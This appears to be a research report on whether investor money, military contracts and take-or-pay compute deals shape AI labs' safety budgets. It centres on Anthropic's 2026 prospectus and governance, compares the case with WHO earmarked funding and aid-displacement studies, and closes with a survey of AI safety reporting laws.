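The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make other labs more cautious about setting limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use the Supply Chain Security Act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants to do. Anthropic gives a similar warning in its request for a rehearing. A lab that fears this treatment might never write a use limit, and outsiders would then have no earlier version of its policy to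 compare with the current one.

### Safety staff and compute

The dispute provides almost no evidence on whether military money shifts safety budgets, because the two sides were arguing about permitted uses. Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's terms without reassigning any safety researchers, and its refusal did not require it to spend more on safety. A purely contractual limit requires very little spending to maintain, especially when the lab cannot monitor whether the customer complies.

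The lawsuits have not produced the staffing records that could show diversion either. Spending figures would miss some of the work because, after the ban, Anthropic kept helping government agencies use Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, and committed what it called "substantial resources" to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

Dima also reports that Anthropic has recently moved more than 100 employees into security, compliance and work on safeguards. The company said it wanted to reduce the risk of models doing things their developers had forbidden, after incidents at other labs. Some of those employees may have worked on the Pentagon contract before, but the company has not said where they came from.

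## Investment tied to cloud and chip spending

Anthropic has agreed to spend about $900 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, much of it with companies that also own part of Anthropic. This is about 4,500 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Most of the details come from the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, and from later amendments. The prospectus gives much more detail about whom Anthropic will pay than about what it will use the chips for.

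### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

The table's figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which covers the October prospectus deal by deal. SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, is SpaceX's AI business, and Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | What Anthropic owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn in rent | Five-year leases | The full rent, except after a default |
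| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | July 2033 | The minimum, whatever it uses |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | April 2036 | The minimum, whatever it uses |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | The minimum, apart from undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | Payment for capacity delivered and accepted |
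| Lambda | About $41.3bn | 2034 | $34.9bn depends on Lambda securing a site |
| AMD | Over $20bn expected | Starts in 2027 | No fixed dollar amount |
| Google and others, for later delivery | $125–150bn (estimate) | Delivery in 2028–31 | Depends on the capacity they provide |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic pays for a minimum capacity even if it doesn't use it all. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, if Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can avoid paying only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract.

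The SpaceXAI deal is the largest one that Anthropic can easily leave. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so cancelling would save Anthropic a lot of money if it decided to slow down. But SpaceXAI, which makes competing models, can cancel too. Anthropic therefore has some protection against paying for excess chips, but less against losing chips it still needs.

### Why the published totals differ

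Press reports put Anthropic's commitments at anywhere from $518 billion to about $900 billion. The estimates vary partly because Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in its October prospectus, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes, so journalists had to add up the deals themselves.

The lowest figure, $518 billion, is from a Reuters report of 29 September on a confidential draft, carried by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It covers spending with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and AMD. Reuters reported that about 80 per cent of this spending either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals total $413.7 billion, almost exactly that share.

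MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion came out on 26 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Tom's Hardware got a range of $782 billion to $807 billion from the deals in the table. The gap between this range and the Reuters figure has two sources:

- Three of the deals had grown since the draft: SpaceXAI's by $36 billion, Microsoft's by $13.5 billion and Google's by $3.4 billion.
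- Reuters had not counted Nscale, Lambda or the chips for later delivery, which add $211 billion to $236 billion.

Fortune's total of $542 billion to $567 billion is harder to interpret. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, Fortune added the same chips for later delivery to $417 billion of other agreements. UA.News dates those agreements to the end of 2025, probably by mistake, since Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's minimum purchases at that time at only about $55 billion, excluding leases.

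On 2 November, Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, which are probably the AMD deal and the chips for later delivery. Without those two items, the deals in the table add up to $637 billion. The other $258 billion or so must come from deals that the October prospectus didn't describe individually or that Anthropic signed or enlarged afterwards. By mid-November the total had risen to $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

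Anthropic may never have to pay some of its own $895.4 billion total. About $213.8 billion is for arrangements that one side can end or that depend on conditions, according to Reuters figures in AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note from an investment firm. The other $682 billion or so, 76 per cent of the total, looks firm.

### How an investment comes back as cloud purchases

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and has an option to invest $20 billion more, according to Mint. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by 2036, more than eight times what Amazon has invested. Amazon can therefore gain from both the cloud payments and the rising value of its stake if Anthropic does well. It also has to build the data centres, and could lose money on them and on its stake if Anthropic fails.

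The other large suppliers have similar arrangements. Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed $10 billion to Anthropic in April 2026 and another $30 billion if Anthropic meets certain milestones. Microsoft committed up to $5 billion in late 2025, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with chips and buy up to $5 billion of its shares. In November, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public one, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

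Anthropic's cloud contracts commit it to a supplier but, as far as the published terms show, don't restrict what it uses the computing for. It owes Amazon the same amount whether it uses the chips to look for dangerous behaviour in a model or to train a more powerful one. By contrast, a donor who restricts a grant decides what the money is for and usually lets the recipient choose its suppliers.

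Amazon has attached a more specific condition to another part of its funding, agreeing to provide up to $15 billion in financing in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. This rewards Anthropic for expanding its capacity and could dilute the share used for safety, because none of the reported milestones requires safety compute to grow at the same rate.

A supplier can also influence a lab without attaching conditions. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that suppliers could curtail, reprice or end its access to compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through them. They develop rival AI models too, and Anthropic acknowledged that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. No public evidence shows that any of them has used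 this position to change Anthropic's safety plan.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic's biggest suppliers have very little formal control over it. Amazon can't own more than 12 per cent of the company, and it has no votes, board seat or right to send an observer to board meetings. Google's stake is about 14 per cent, with a contractual limit of 15 per cent. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

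| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | The seven founders, through a company | 50.1 per cent of votes on ordinary stockholder matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |

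Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to help balance profit against its public mission. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Public shareholders can't choose those four or outvote the founders on ordinary matters. A supplier can't gain votes from its Class N shares either, because the shares generally gain votes only when the supplier transfers them to an unaffiliated buyer.

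The founders' 50.1 per cent was a late addition. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first confidential draft of the prospectus had no founder share and left control with the trust. The change gives the founders more protection against outside shareholders who want to cut safety spending. It also makes the safety plan depend more on the founders, since they can overrule the trust if enough employees side with them, as thezvi points out. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

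A founder keeps a say in the Class F vote until they have sold or given away 98 per cent of the shares they held at the listing. Founders could therefore keep a lot of control with fairly little money at stake. That might make them less worried about the share price when a safety decision is expensive, but nothing requires them to use their votes to support safety.

### What take-or-pay does when revenue falls

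A hypothetical lab with revenue of 50 and take-or-pay compute costs of 40 has 10 left for everything else, including salaries, safety grants and profit. If revenue falls by 10 per cent, the lab still owes 40 and has 5 left. The table compares this lab with one that can cut its compute costs in line with revenue.

| | At the start | Revenue falls 10%, take-or-pay | Revenue falls 10%, flexible costs | Revenue rises 10%, take-or-pay |
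|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| Compute costs | 40 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Left for everything else | 10 | 5 | 9 | 15 |

With $R$ for revenue and $C$ for the fixed cost, a small percentage change in revenue changes what is left by

$$\frac{R}{R-C}$$

times as much. Here that is 50 divided by 10, so the lab feels every change in revenue five times over. If it had committed 45 instead of 40, the multiple would be 10.

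The lab can choose how to cover the shortfall. Suppose it had planned to spend 2 on safety staff and 6 on other staff, but now has only 5 for both. It could cut sales staff, use savings or raise more money before cutting safety staff. It may be more likely to cut safety staff than sales staff, because that loses less revenue in the short run, but this would depend on who made the decision.

Anthropic's own spending commitments are large enough for this to matter. It expects to pay $69.8 billion of them in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. Without growth, that would come to $67.8 billion over a year, less than the committed payments alone. But revenue had risen by 47 per cent in a single quarter, so assuming no growth is very pessimistic.

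Anthropic also had large reserves. At the end of June it held about $131.7 billion, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, and the total was almost the same three months later. It expected about $79.4 billion from the November share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the private sale added $26 billion. Together these sums would cover the 12-month bill more than three times over, so Anthropic has no immediate need to take money from its safety budget to pay for chips.

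This cushion will matter less later. Anthropic expects to spend $447.5 billion of the total before the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. That averages about $116 billion a year after the first 12 months. Anthropic would need much higher revenue or more money from investors to sustain that.

Compute spending can reduce profits even when revenue is growing. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, along with $2 billion in non-cash charges for its donation programme. Anthropic had too little capacity under its long contracts and had to buy more at a higher price, which is almost the opposite of the take-or-pay problem. A lab that avoided long commitments would face this cost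 more often, so signing fewer of them wouldn't necessarily leave more money for safety.

### Safety's share of the chips

Chips covered by a spending commitment can be used for safety research as well as for other work. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" in its prospectus, as Gan notes, and moves it between research, model development, customers and internal use. A chip that serves paying customers one day could therefore, in principle, run a safety test the next.

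Take-or-pay contracts might help safety researchers get compute in a downturn. If customers used Claude less, Anthropic would have idle chips it had already paid for, and running safety experiments on them would cost little extra. But the downturn could also leave less money to pay the people who design the experiments. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it has, so few chips are idle for now.

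Gan uses the accounts to estimate roughly how much of Anthropic's compute spending goes to serving paying customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving them and $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes, according to Tom's Hardware. At least 73 per cent of compute spending therefore went to other uses, compared with at least 62 per cent in 2025.

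Gan points out that the 73 per cent includes free users, Anthropic's internal use of Claude and some safety work, as well as work to make models more powerful. His figure is also a share of spending, and a dollar buys more processing on some chips than on others. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, for training, research and internal use.

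Safety has no line of its own among the three main costs that Tom's Hardware describes, which are cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research is presumably part of research and development, although a separate figure could appear elsewhere in the nearly 440-page document. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

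Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one week of July. If that share had held for the whole first half of 2026 and applied to all of the $5.93 billion, safety compute would have cost about $356 million, or 4 per cent of all compute spending. This calculation is very rough, because one week may not be typical and the $5.93 billion includes internal use that may have nothing to do with research. The true figure could easily be half or twice as much.

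The prospectus gives some indication of what Anthropic would do with extra chips. thezvi reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Safety researchers would therefore compete for chips with work the company considers essential to its survival. This competition would exist without Amazon's or Google's money, but the money makes the pool of chips much larger.

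### OpenAI's suppliers and investors

Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, which owns part of the company, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is nearly $17 billion, more than the total of about $13 billion that Microsoft had invested by the end of 2023. OpenAI has since bought from more suppliers. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) lists deals with AMD and Nvidia and a five-year, $300 billion cloud partnership with Oracle.

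Microsoft reportedly provided part of its investment in OpenAI as computing credits, though the amount is unconfirmed. OpenAI could have used the credits, like Nvidia's pledge to British researchers, for safety experiments but not for salaries. Because the credits could be used only for compute, they don't explain why OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of it.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, and Amazon have also reportedly attached conditions to their investments in OpenAI. The terms are unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether they affected how OpenAI is governed, and neither investor is known to have set conditions on safety staff or compute. The merger veto that Microsoft reportedly obtained in an earlier deal is better evidence that a supplier's investment changed a safety promise.

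### Promises that new money will support safety

When a lab announces that a funding round "will support safety research", it is stating an intention. The promise binds the lab only if the investment contract sets an amount or share for that research, or lets someone withhold money when the lab falls short. Labs also tell investors about other plans for the same money. In its May 2026 funding announcement, which the investor GIC republished, Anthropic said its partners would help it add compute "at the pace our customers need".

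Dario Amodei made a stronger promise when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. He said the company would continue investing in safety research and would not give in to business pressure. It would pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He gave no budget, staffing level or test for deciding when the company had waited long enough.

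thezvi read the prospectus as more cautious. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but wanted any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry. Amodei's statement does not directly contradict this, since a company can delay one unsafe model without slowing its overall programme. But an investor who had read only the prospectus probably would not have expected such a firm promise.

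As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The board could use this duty to defend an expensive delay in releasing a model. But the duty doesn't set a minimum for safety spending, and directors could also decide that the right balance was to release the model and keep up with competitors.

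Investors may have had more influence over the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round on 12 February, 12 days before its new safety framework took effect, but does not claim that one caused the other. The order is slightly reassuring because the investors invested while the pledge was still publicly in force. But they may have known that Anthropic was about to drop it, and Anthropic could have done so with the next round in mind.

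Critics see the compute deals as a sign of Anthropic's priorities. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes how Nathan Calvin listed $500 billion in compute deals among the decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei replied with his own list, which included delaying the Mythos model, filtering out dangerous biology requests and the clash with the Pentagon. The Mythos delay is the most relevant of these because it suggests that Anthropic has been willing to hold back a product while it still had to pay for compute.

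Future delays in releasing models will be more expensive. Anthropic's spending commitments for the 12 months from September 2026 average $5.8 billion a month, and it will owe most of that even if it delays a new model. It has enough cash to wait several months. By 2030, the monthly average is likely to be nearer $10 billion, and the same decision could depend on whether investors will keep funding the delay.

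## Earmarked health funding, where the effect has been measured

Unlike AI labs, the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes how much money it raised, along with its planned and actual spending on each part of its work. Economists have also estimated for decades what governments do with their own money when somebody else pays for clinics or schools. Their estimates vary widely, but the reasons they vary can help us think about labs.

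### A full budget with large gaps

WHO's member states approve its budget every two years, but their compulsory dues covered only 17 per cent of the base programmes in the 2024–25 budget, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly recap financial crunch affected mandates and future leadership*. The base programmes are WHO's regular work, excluding polio eradication and emergency appeals. Voluntary contributions pay for most of what dues don't cover, and donors earmark most of those contributions.

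WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) shows that flexible money, which WHO can spend as it chooses, made up 42 per cent of base funding at the end of March 2025, 15 months into the budget. Dues provided 19 percentage points of this, overhead charges 14 and unrestricted gifts 9. WHO levies the overhead charges on voluntary contributions, which are mostly earmarked, so about a third of its flexible money depends on those contributions.

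The base programmes had 96 per cent of their approved funding, counting gifts still under negotiation. The table shows how unevenly that funding was spread across some of WHO's goals, which WHO calls outcomes. The last column gives the share of WHO's own performance indicators that met their targets, taken from its *Executive Overview* of results for 2024–25.

| Outcome | Approved budget ($m) | Funding, with expected gifts ($m) | Funded | Indicators met |
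|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to medicines and vaccines | 319.0 | 360.2 | 113% | 54% |
| Access to health services | 1,534.7 | 1,705.8 | 111% | 47% |
| Determinants of health | 118.8 | 105.0 | 88% | 86% |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies | 485.7 | 282.7 | 58% | 38% |
| Preparing countries for emergencies | 404.5 | 202.4 | 50% | 86% |
| Reducing financial hardship | 112.7 | 49.1 | 44% | 50% |

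Medicines and health services together had $212 million more than their approved budgets. That would have covered the $202 million missing from emergency preparedness, but WHO can't move specified contributions, its term for earmarked gifts, to another purpose. Health services money was also unevenly spread within WHO, with headquarters at 172 per cent of its budget for that outcome and the Americas office at 67 per cent. WHO still had several hundred million dollars to assign, but expected this to improve the overall funding situation only slightly.

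Donors seem to be only part of the explanation. Excluding leadership and administration, health services made up 39 per cent of the approved budget and received 38 per cent of WHO's flexible money, even though that part of the budget was already fully funded. Emergency preparedness made up 10 per cent of the budget and received 10 per cent of the flexible money. WHO says it uses flexible funds to fill gaps, but these figures look much closer to a proportional split. WHO may have had little choice, because it spends much of its flexible money on existing staff.

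The restrictions also made it harder to pay those staff. In March 2025 WHO was $210 million short of its approved base budget, but it forecast a $317 million shortage for salaries alone. The salary gap could exceed the total because most of the available money was earmarked. The immediate trigger was the US decision to leave WHO, which led the agency to cut the dues it expected for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million. Earmarking didn't cause that loss, but it limited the money WHO could use to cover it. WHO closed the salary gap by the end of the year, partly by shrinking its workforce. *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) quotes its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as saying that 1,241 posts had gone.

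The last column of the table doesn't support using funding gaps as a measure of lost results. Emergency preparedness met six of its seven targets with half its money, while health services met seven of 15 with more than its full budget. WHO attributes the first result to well-established tools, and some targets were presumably easier than others. Measuring the effect of the missing money would require an estimate of what the same programme would have achieved with full funding.

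### Raising members' dues

WHO's members agreed in 2022 to raise dues gradually to 50 per cent of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. In 2020–21 dues had covered 16 per cent of the approved budget, according to WHO. By May 2026 members had approved two of the five planned increases, with the others due in 2027, 2029 and 2031 (Infobae, *Tedros pide a los Estados miembros cumplir con los aumentos pendientes*, 2026). The second increase, approved in 2025, applied to the 2026–27 budget. If the last one also takes effect the year after it is approved, it will start in 2032, after the original deadline.

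Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget* puts dues at 40 per cent of the $4.2 billion base budget for 2026–27. This looks too high, because adding the latest 20 per cent increase to the $1.148 billion originally planned for 2024–25 gives about $1.38 billion, or 33 per cent. Even the lower figure assumes that someone pays the share the United States used to owe.

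Dues have also gained share partly because the budget shrank. WHO had planned to spend $5.3 billion in 2026–27 before it cut the total to $4.2 billion, and the same $1.38 billion in dues would have covered only 26 per cent of the original plan.

Tedros wants the reform to stop WHO being "a contractor to the biggest donors". He said in February 2026 that WHO had raised 85 per cent of the base budget for 2026–27, and in May that he expected to reach 90 per cent. In the February speech, covered in Anews' *WHO chief calls 2025 a year of stark contrasts* (2026), he named emergency preparedness and health financing among the areas that earmarking still left short of money. Both were also short in the previous budget, so the shortfalls don't look temporary.

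The governments that approve WHO's budget also provide many of the earmarked gifts. The European Union acknowledged at the 2026 assembly that member states share responsibility for the balance between the two kinds of money, according to EEAS's *WHA79*. A government can vote for emergency preparedness in the budget and then give its own money to a disease programme that its voters care more about. If most donors do this, the members together fund a different plan from the one they approved.

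### Does aid replace a government's own health spending?

WHO's figures show where the money went, but they can't show whether aid replaced a recipient's own spending, because that depends on what the recipient would have spent without it. *Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries* (Lu et al., The Lancet, 2010), the most influential attempt to measure this substitution, estimated that for every dollar of health aid a government received, it cut health spending from its own resources by between $0.43 and $1.14.

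$100 million of aid adds $57 million to total health spending at the low end of the range and reduces it by $14 million at the high end. The high-end result is difficult to explain as ordinary budgeting, since the government would have to withdraw more than the donor gave. Lu and colleagues also found that aid to organisations outside government was associated with higher domestic government spending on health, so the way donors deliver aid may matter as much as the amount.

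Lu and colleagues studied developing countries from 1995 to 2006. They related changes in each government's health spending to the aid it received, controlling for its past spending and factors such as national income. Health spending can also affect aid, because donors may give more to a country whose health budget is collapsing. They therefore used earlier values of the variables as stand-ins, called instruments. The estimate is reliable only if these instruments pick out the changes in aid that current spending did not cause.

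The data have a more basic problem. Governments don't usually report health spending from their own resources separately, so Lu and colleagues calculated it by subtracting aid from total government health spending. Suppose a government spends 100 on health, including 12 of aid, but the donor recorded giving 20. Subtracting 20 from 100 gives 80 for the government's own spending, when the correct figure is 88. Overstated aid therefore looks the same as a cut in the government's own health spending. Aid can easily be overstated when a donor pays foreign consultants directly and counts the cost as aid to the government.

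Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, tried to remove this error by separating aid that passes through the recipient's budget from aid that doesn't. He used technical cooperation, such as expert advice and training, to represent the second kind. Technical cooperation displaced little or none of recipients' own spending on health or education, and his overall estimates of displacement were lower than those in many earlier studies.

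Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the 2010 study's data in 2012 and argued that the result depended too much on outlying and conflicting observations to guide policy. They returned to the dispute in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013). The dispute matters because it affects which countries get aid and whether donors send it through governments. Christopher Murray, Lu and two colleagues published a reply alongside the paper, calling for more data and better statistical methods. In *Do changes in development assistance for health crowd out domestic investment* (2019), Patenaude still thought that most earlier researchers had struggled to separate cause from effect. To try to separate them, he assembled 237,656 donor transactions with 174 recipients between 2000 and 2015.

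*Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, a more recent study, again links health aid that goes through the budget to lower government health spending relative to the size of the economy. It also links both kinds of health aid to lower payments by patients, measured the same way. These associations don't establish cause, but they suggest that a donor can help patients even where the government withdraws some of its own money.

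Aid that goes through a government's budget seems likely to replace some of the government's own spending. The amount is much less certain, and the $0.43 figure is better treated as one disputed estimate than as a rate that applies to other countries, let alone to companies.

*Measuring the Displacement and Replacement of Government Health Expenditure* (Dieleman and Hanlon, 2014) found that governments cut their own health spending when aid rose but did not reliably restore it when aid fell. A temporary grant could therefore leave a programme with less money than it had before the grant.

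### Why earmarked money sometimes stays put

Studies of grants within rich countries have often found less substitution than economists expected. Suppose the national government gives a town a dollar for its schools. In simple theory, the town is a dollar richer and should treat the grant like any other income. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) reports that residents normally spend roughly 5 to 10 cents of each extra dollar of private income on local public services. The school budget should therefore rise by no more than about 10 cents, and the town should use the rest to lower local taxes. Many studies find a much larger rise, which economists call the flypaper effect because the money sticks where it lands.

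A good test comes from Title I, a US programme that began in 1965 and gives schools money for educating poor children. *Local Responses to Federal Grants* (Cascio, Gordon and Reber, 2013) studied its introduction in the South. A district's grant depended largely on how many poor children it had in earlier census data, so the district couldn't get more by lobbying or changing its own budget. A dollar of Title I money raised school spending by 46 cents in the average district, and by nearly a dollar in districts with less room to cut their own contributions.

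This finding is more consistent with the health aid research than it sounds. If 46 cents of each grant dollar stays in the schools, the other 54 cents has replaced local money, which is more substitution than the lowest estimate by Lu and colleagues. School economists call 46 cents a strong flypaper effect because they expected at most 10 cents, but a donor who expected the full dollar to stay would be disappointed.

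The measured effect can also depend on when spending is measured. Gordon (2004), in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?*, studied later changes in Title I grants, which jump when new census figures come out. School spending at first rose by about a dollar for each additional grant dollar. Within three years, local governments had cut their own contributions enough to offset most of the gain, so a study of only the first year would have overstated the grants' lasting effect.

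Some of the flypaper effect may also come from which places get grants. *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (Knight, 2002) examined federal highway grants. States that want more roads spend more of their own money on them and also push harder for federal grants, so the two rise together even if the grants don't increase total road spending. When Knight isolated the part of the grants that came from the political power of each state's members of Congress, he found that federal money largely replaced state money. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between recipients who sought a grant and those who didn't, but it doesn't overturn the Title I estimate, which relied on a formula.

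### What PEFA assessments can and can't show

The studies of aid and grants mostly track one kind of spending at a time. PEFA assessments cover a government's whole budget and include composition variance, which measures how far spending by purpose departs from the approved plan. *How Far Have PFM Reforms Come in Africa?* (Andrews 2010) compared assessments of 31 African countries and found that governments were generally better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out. Uganda's variance of 14.5 per cent fits this pattern.

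PEFA scores are much less informative about whether donor money outside the budget makes this worse. Until 2016 the method left out donor-funded projects because governments had little control over them. Even under the newer method, money that appears in neither the budget nor the government's accounts affects the score only if the government moves its own money in response, for example by taking funds out of health after a donor builds clinics. A country could therefore score well while donors paid for a great deal of work outside the plan. No PEFA-based study appears to have isolated this effect.

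WHO's accounts do include its donors' money, so they allow a partial test. Applying the PEFA formula to spending on WHO's 12 base outcomes up to March 2025 gives a variance of 15 per cent, close to Uganda's figure. WHO spent $105 million more on health services and $59 million less on emergency preparedness than it would have if spending had been in proportion to each outcome's budget. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since the figures cover only 15 months of a 24-month budget.

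For the full two years, the figure across WHO's four large budget segments is 21 per cent. This is a less fair test because two of the segments are polio and emergencies, where spending depends on outbreaks and wars. Polio spending was 159 per cent of its approved budget. Neither calculation separates the effect of earmarking from the effects of losing US money or of WHO's own decisions.

### How far this applies to AI labs

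The WHO lesson that best applies to AI labs is that a nearly full overall budget can hide a severe shortage in one area. WHO had raised 96 per cent of its base budget but had only half of what it needed for emergency preparedness. Similarly, a lab that announces record funding, or even record spending on safety, could have too few people to test its models for a particular danger. Outsiders would need figures for each kind of safety work to notice such a shortage.

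WHO can't easily fill its gaps because more than half of its base funding comes with a theme or purpose attached. That explanation is much less convincing when a large AI lab uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI get most of their money from customers and investors, who generally don't specify which research team should get it, so managers could usually hire more safety staff by spending less on something else. The labs' long compute contracts reduce that freedom only partly, since each lab still decides what to run on the chips. A shortage of safety staff at these labs is therefore better evidence of their own priorities than a shortfall would be at WHO, or at a nonprofit such as FAR.AI, which held most of its net assets under donor restrictions at the end of 2024.

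The Title I results support the idea that a safety grant adds more at a university with few chips than at a large lab that can cut its own safety budget. But the 46-cent figure doesn't carry over to labs, because school districts answer to local taxpayers who want lower taxes, while a lab might move the money it saves into training a larger model.

The problem Knight identified with highway grants would probably be worse for AI. A lab whose leaders care about safety is more likely both to spend its own money on it and to apply for a safety grant. Labs with grants might therefore spend more on safety than labs without them even if the grants had no effect. A funder could get better evidence by choosing at random among equally good applicants, but that would be hard with only a handful of large labs.

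Rapid growth makes it harder still to estimate what a lab would have spent without a grant. Suppose a government and a lab each spend 100 of their own money on a purpose, and each then receives a grant of 10 for it. Without the grant, the government's spending would have grown to between 102 and 106, and the lab's to between 130 and 170. If each spends 10 less of its own money than it would have without the grant, the government spends between 92 and 96, which is below its expected range. The lab spends between 120 and 160, and most of that range overlaps with what it might have spent anyway. A researcher with complete accounts from both could therefore detect the government's cut but miss the lab's.

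Health economists could debate the effect using data from many countries and years. There are only a few leading labs, with short histories and no approved public budgets, so even a perfect statistical method would have little data to work with. Internal budget records would be more useful, especially if they also covered the period after a grant ended. If labs behave like the governments that Dieleman and Hanlon studied, managers who cut the lab's own safety spending when a grant begins may not restore it when the grant ends.

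## Reporting and audit rules now in place

None of the main AI safety laws or agreements requires a lab to publish how much money, staff or compute its safety work gets. These rules could still expose the effect of earmarked money if that money led a lab to miss a promised test or rewrite a policy. Older rules for grants and charities require much closer tracking of staff time and restricted money, but most don't apply to the large AI companies.

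To compare the rules, suppose a lab's safety plan assumes that an engineer will spend five days a week testing models for dangerous capabilities. The lab then wins a contract, and she spends three of those days building a tool for the customer. If she costs the lab $500,000 a year, $300,000 of that now goes to the contract instead of safety.

### Who has to report what

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the three laws are very similar, except that Illinois also requires audits. California passed two more laws in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors rather than labs.

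| Instrument | Who it covers | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers, with some duties for smaller ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | State attorney general | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 | State attorney general | $1m, then $3m for later violations | January 2027 |
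| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers, with some duties for smaller ones | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Outside auditor and state attorney general | $1m, then $3m for later violations | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | Auditors that want state designation | Report methods and relevant changes in funding | State Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
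| AB 1405 (California) | Anyone selling AI audits for compliance with state law | Register and stay independent of clients | State Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | January 2029 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Send frameworks and model reports to the EU; give risk staff appropriate resources | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
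| White House commitment | Six companies | Internal controls, outside audits and a board committee | Auditors and the committee | None announced | September 2026 |

SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The information on the Illinois penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor.

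### What California's law would reveal

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and makes sure its staff carry out the process. It doesn't have to include a budget or a headcount.

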